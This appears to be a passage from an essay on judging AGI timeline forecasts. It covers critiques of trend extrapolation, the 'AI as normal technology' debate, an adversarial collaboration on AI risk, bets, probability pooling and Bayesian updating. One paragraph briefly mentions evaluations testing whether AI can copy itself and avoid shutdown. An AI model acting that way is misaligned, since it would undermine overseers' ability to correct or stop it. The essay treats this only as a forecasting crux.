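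The forecasters themselves have moved away from relying on time horizons alone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that one of the method's "huge weaknesses" is strong disagreement about superexponential growth, which can lead to vastly different predictions. titotal had made a similar point 14 months earlier. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the forecasters despite their improved model. titotal had warned that their wide ranges were still too narrow, and he seems to have been right, but progress was faster than they expected.

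The critique also has gaps. Its author proposed no alternative model and gave no probability for 2027, because he thought precise dates would only encourage overconfidence. But he said he was confident that a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself without more computers, wouldn't work. Two readers asked for his reasons, since this is one of the main questions in the debate. He also advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty, and another reader pointed out that such plans have to allow for superhuman coders in 2027.

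### Accepting fast progress and disputing its effects

Some critics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), criticise these predictions without arguing about growth curves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" although both transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it, so a reader who doubts the prediction could still accept the recommendation.

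The prediction relies on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, say that in a broad set of fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

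Slow adoption doesn't count against a prediction that AI will be *able* to do most cognitive work by 2028. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the systems imagined in the essay *AI as normal technology* sound almost like AGI, and that it's unclear why anyone would call them normal. A reader who takes that essay as a rebuttal of "AGI by 2028" may therefore be misreading it.

Some of the replies concern facts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have refuted, or will soon refute, the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion. The objection about forecasting is reasonable, since specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. But the paper also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. A concession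 like that is more useful to an evaluator than further objections, because it shows which predictions the two sides share.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between an AI's abilities and its effects. They think many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles, and that some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe, do the same. They think people who defend the status quo take the obstacles seriously but neglect the potential. The three take both seriously and have founded a research organisation to study the combination.

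Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe. If regulators can, a forecast that assumes today's delays will give too late a date for the cures.

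Obstacles of this kind matter much less inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish it. The argument's more relevant point for a prediction of SAR is that AI has improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test this regularly by asking agents to do open-ended research, as in the experiment where reviewers rejected both AI-written papers. They have therefore named a result that would count against them, which is reviewers starting to accept such papers. They don't give a date or a probability for this, so we can't yet tell how much they disagree with someone who expects SAR in 2028.

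### Twenty-two people who tried to settle it

One might expect critics and believers to end up closer together if they all met these standards. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in spring 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

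They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small shift wasn't all due to the discussions, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI was getting more public and political attention.

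Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

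The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind), preferably ones that would be settled by 2030. For example, a good crux for a worried participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might be whether some reassuring event happens by 2030, which she thinks is 20% likely. If it happens, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average out to her current 25%, as they should.

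One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

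The deeper disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, including ours, have often driven others extinct. No benchmark result due by 2030 could settle which starting point is better.

The project was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary readers may be easier to persuade. It also concerned catastrophe, and a dispute about the date of AGI should have better cruxes, since AGI's arrival would settle it. One result probably applies to both disputes. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. People have good reason to take notice when colleagues whose judgement they trust change their minds, but a group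 whose members all wait for one another can be slow to react to new evidence.

### What a bet reveals

To bet on a prediction, both sides have to agree on its wording and on a judge. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if it can't.

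The odds are more informative than the fact that they bet. If only the money mattered, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000) to accept these terms, while Marcus could accept them if he saw just a 9% chance that AI would fall short. Marcus could therefore have taken the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, although his writing makes clear that he doesn't think so. Brundage's side suggests great confidence, unless he valued the publicity or was happy to give to charity anyway.

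Some people who expect AGI soon have a good reason to refuse a bet on it. In a forum discussion of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but recognised that this wouldn't work for people who think doom or utopia is certain soon after AGI. Suppose someone expects money to be worth a tenth as much to her once AGI exists. In an even bet of $10,000, she would risk the full sum to win the equivalent of $1,000, so she could refuse the bet without doubting her forecast unless she was at least about 91% sure of AGI by the deadline.

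The usual solution is to pay the believer first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. This is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone who expected the world to survive might also accept if he needed the cash. The commenter saw this problem too. A believer who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that first, and take the bet only if she still wants more money now.

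Bets on nearer events avoid most of these difficulties. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 could bet that METR's 50% horizon for public models will pass 167 hours by the end of September, which it will if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. She would collect her winnings while the money was still useful to her. A sceptic who accepts the trend but doubts that it leads to SAR could decline the bet and explain why.

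## Combining the evidence into a probability and revising it

Suppose an evaluator has to estimate the probability that an AI system meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, will be on sale by December 31, 2027, about 13 months away.

Her two estimates are 3%, from a reference class, and 50%, from a model that extends current trends. The 3% is generous, since Laplace's rule gives only 2.7% for the two years to the end of 2028. Both estimates, like all the other probabilities and costs in her example, are illustrative, and anyone using the method should substitute their own.

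### Two ways to combine 3% and 50%

The simple average of 3% and 50% is 26.5%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% means odds of 3/97, and 50% means odds of 1. The geometric mean is the square root of 3/97 × 1, or about 0.176, which converts back to a probability of 0.176/1.176, or about 15%.

The reason to use odds is that each piece of evidence multiplies them. As Eric Neyman explains in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), taking their geometric mean therefore averages the strength of the evidence behind the forecasts. Going from 3% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 32. Going from 3% to 15% multiplies them by 5.7, the square root of 32. An evaluator who chooses 15% therefore starts from the reference class and treats the trend as evidence that is 5.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Choosing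 26.5% treats it as about 12 times as likely.

Neyman illustrates the difference with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives almost no chance to the bed she checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The simple average gives the third bed about 50%, while the geometric method gives it about 95%. The geometric method's answer is much better because each expert had a good reason to rule out a bed.

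Tests on real forecasts mostly favour the geometric method, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that this method beat averaging the probabilities on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. On about 850 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric method had a Brier score of 0.130 and the simple average 0.138 (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weighting made more difference than the choice of method.

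The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average instead. Suppose the evaluator thinks that one of her two models is roughly right and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The probability of AGI is then half of 3% plus half of 50%, which is the simple average. The geometric method can also give inconsistent answers. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric method gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% rather than 100%.

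A single careless answer can also distort the geometric mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which combining 0.1% and 50% this way produces about 3%, while the simple average is 25%. If the 0.1% came from someone who had hardly thought about the question, 3% would be a poor estimate.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that averaging probabilities can be defended as a procedure for a group, but not as the best use of what its members know. That is a good reason to prefer the geometric method when combining the probabilities of experts who have each weighed the evidence. It is a weaker reason when the probabilities come from two models with incompatible assumptions, where the essay's argument applies.

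### When one estimate deserves more weight

Two commenters on the essay show why we can't tell from the numbers alone which estimate to trust. In the first example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth wrongly says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In the second, nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and judging by the sequence's length, they also say one in 100 million. The tenth correctly says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

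To choose the weights, the evaluator has to consider what each estimate is based on. The 3% leaves out all measurements of AI's abilities, which is a reason to give it less weight. The 50% comes from a trend that mostly concerns software, while the claim covers every office occupation. The table shows how much her answer depends on the weights.

| Weight on the trend model | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
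|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 29.5% |

She settles on 15%, the equal-weight geometric mean. Averaging the probabilities with a 25% weight on the trend would give roughly the same number. She should also record the two original estimates, because a reader who sees only "15%" can't tell that they were so far apart. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) also discusses methods that produce imprecise probabilities instead of a single number.

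### Revising the estimate with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how new evidence should change a probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose she watches the Remote Labor Index, where the best AI completed 41.3% of freelance projects acceptably in November 2026. She thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI will reach 80% by the end of June 2027 if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Reaching 80% would be three times as likely if the claim is true, so that result would raise her odds from 15:85 to 45:85 and her probability from 15% to about 35%. The chance that no AI reaches 80% is 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so that result would halve her odds and lower her probability to about 8%.

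The chance of the evidence if the claim is *false* is usually harder to judge. The claim is false even if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2031, and AI would probably be improving quickly in those worlds too, so imagining only a world where progress has stalled can make the estimate too low. If she accounts for this and raises her estimate from 20% to 40%, the same result raises her probability for the claim only from 15% to 21%.

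Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. News that a model has set a benchmark record is weak evidence. A forecaster who gives the claim a 15% chance might have put the probability of a record this winter at 99% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. The news should then raise her estimate only to 15.5%. A blind trial in which an AI beat the 90th-percentile professional in twenty randomly chosen occupations would be much stronger evidence. If she had given that result an 80% chance under a true claim and 2% under a false one, she should go from 15% to 88%, even if such a large change feels reckless.

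### Counting each piece of evidence once

Suppose that METR publishes a longer time horizon, a benchmark index that includes METR's tasks rises, and a well-known forecaster cites both and moves her predicted date earlier. If an evaluator starts at 15% and counts the same measurements three times, with a likelihood ratio of three each time, her probability will rise to 35%, then 61%, then 83%.

To avoid this, she should judge each new piece of evidence *given what she already knows*. Once she has seen METR's result, she might think the forecaster was 90% likely to change her forecast date if the claim is true and 85% likely if it is false. The forecaster's announcement should then raise her probability only from 35% to 36%. The trend model behind her original 50% may also have used METR's earlier data. If so, a new result exactly on the trend should change her estimate less than it would for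 someone who had never seen the graph.

Neyman gives an example of why overlap between experts' evidence matters. A coin has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each now gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Their combined estimate should still be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because then there have been two heads.

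Whether forecasters share evidence can matter much more when the starting probability is low. Suppose two forecasters both started at 3% for AGI and moved to 15%. Their combined estimate should stay at 15% if they read the same report, but rise to about 50% if they relied on independent evidence.

Some researchers "extremize" a group's average forecast by moving it further from the starting probability, or from 50% if they don't know the starting probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports earlier findings that simple averages are underconfident. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, one cause is that random errors near 0% and 100% can go mostly in one direction, which pushes the average towards 50%. I would not extremize forecasts of AGI, because so many forecasters rely on the same few measurements. The result would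 also depend on the starting probability, since a 15% forecast would fall if moved away from 50% but rise if moved away from 3%.

### Frequent revisions and predictable ones

Before the Remote Labor Index result is known, the evaluator can calculate the expected change in her estimate. The overall chance that an AI reaches 80% is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20%, or 26%. Her estimate therefore has a 26% chance of rising by 19.6 percentage points and a 74% chance of falling by 6.9. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are each about 5.1 points, so the expected change is zero.

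This has to be true of any consistent set of probabilities. If she expected to be at 20% on average after the result, she would already have reason to be at 20% now. A rise and a fall don't have to be equally likely, though. She will probably lower her estimate after the result, but she can't do so in advance because the smaller chance of a large rise offsets the likely fall.

A deadline has the same effect. If the claim has a 15% chance of coming true over 13 months, spread evenly, six uneventful months should lower the estimate to about 8%. A run of revisions in one direction, such as the AI Futures Project's in 2026, therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has made a mistake. Revisions that failed to cancel out across many unrelated questions would be much stronger evidence of a mistake.

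In a 2023 essay about the danger from AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith derives the rule that a forecaster should never give more than a one-in-*x* chance to her probability later being *x* times as high. If our evaluator's probability is now 15%, she can give at most a 30% chance to it ever reaching 50%, and a sceptic at 3% can give at most a 6% chance. If the sceptic admits that next year's models will quite likely convince him, he should raise his estimate now.

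Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. He had given a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance to the kind of advanced AI that could cause one. These implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if such AI were built. When he imagined facing it, he realised he would be much more worried than that, so his 5% was too low.

Frequent revision is often a sign of skill. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. Small steps may be more a symptom of accuracy than a cause, because the people who took them had better forecasts from the start. Someone who begins with a poor estimate shouldn't correct it slowly just to imitate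 them.

Forecasters can also revise too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. For a forecaster who starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the total should average *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. For a starting probability of 15%, that is 0.1275. One jump of 20 points adds 0.04 to the total, while ten steps of two points add only 0.004. In data from over 3,000 forecasters, movement was on average 20% greater than correct updating would produce.

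But one forecaster's record on one question rarely proves anything. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25, but Augenblick and Rabin's proof lets us reject correct updating with 95% confidence only when the total reaches 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31, about five times the expected total. They also show that no such limit applies to someone who reports only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, unless we know how uncertain she was. This is another reason to ask forecasters for the probability of AGI by a fixed date.

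### Indicators to write down in advance

The evaluator can guard against reinterpreting results by writing down in advance what she will look for and how she will react. Each row below starts from a probability of 15%.

| Indicator | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 30, 2027, an AI completes 80% of Remote Labor Index projects acceptably | 60% | 20% | 35% | 8% |
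| By June 30, 2027, METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours | 95% | 80% | 17% | 4% |
| By September 30, 2027, reviewers who don't know who wrote it accept an AI's paper on an open-ended research question | 50% | 15% | 37% | 9% |
| By September 30, 2027, METR reports that horizons have taken at least seven months to double over the past year | 5% | 25% | 3% | 18% |
| By September 30, 2027, two of the three leading companies have kept their best models off the market for six months | 5% | 20% | 4% | 17% |

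The last two would lower her estimate if they happened. A company could build an AI that meets every other part of LEAP's definition, but the claim would still be false if nobody could buy it.

A result can beat experts' forecasts and still be weak evidence, as the second indicator shows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. But METR's November figures suggest that one or two more doublings would be enough to reach eight hours. Reaching it by June would therefore barely raise the evaluator's estimate, while failing to reach it would lower the estimate a lot.

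She can't simply multiply the ratios if several of these things happen, because the first three all depend partly on the same models improving. After the first result, she should revise the chances in the other rows.

### Acting on a probability below 50%

AGI can be worth preparing for even if a government ministry thinks it is unlikely. Suppose a plan to support laid-off office workers costs $10 million and would save $200 million if the prediction came true. The plan is worthwhile if the probability is above 5% (10/200). Its expected saving is $30 million at a probability of 15%, but only $6 million at 3%, in which case the ministry should spend the money on something else.

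It often helps to work out this threshold before arguing about the probability. An official who puts the probability at 15% and a colleague who puts it at 50% can both support the plan. They can also agree that a student shouldn't abandon an accounting degree if that makes sense only above 60%. Their disagreement matters for decisions with thresholds between 15% and 50%. If the threshold is 20%, even the choice between the two pooling methods changes the decision, so they should re-examine the reasons for the 3% and 50% estimates.

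Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise plan for early AGI and decide in advance what would make them reassess, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also point out that an official can't tell from a forecast of 20% alone whether a policy would change that probability. A forecast of what would happen with and without the policy would be more useful.

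Planners who use scenarios still have to judge probability, because they must decide which scenarios are "plausible" and money they spend on one can't go to another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems.

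That answer works for those measures because their value depends little on the date, but not for the $10 million plan, which is worth its cost only if AGI arrives by the end of 2027. A scenario can help the ministry work out what such a plan would need to include, but the ministry needs a probability to decide whether to pay for it.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because it is hard to know in advance what an AI milestone will mean. The ministry can instead use its indicators to decide when to recalculate. If an AI completes 80% of the Remote Labor Index by June, the estimate rises to 35% and the plan's expected saving to about $69 million, which could justify a larger plan. If none does, the expected saving falls to about $16 million, which is enough to justify the plan if most of the $200 million could still be saved that late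 in the year.
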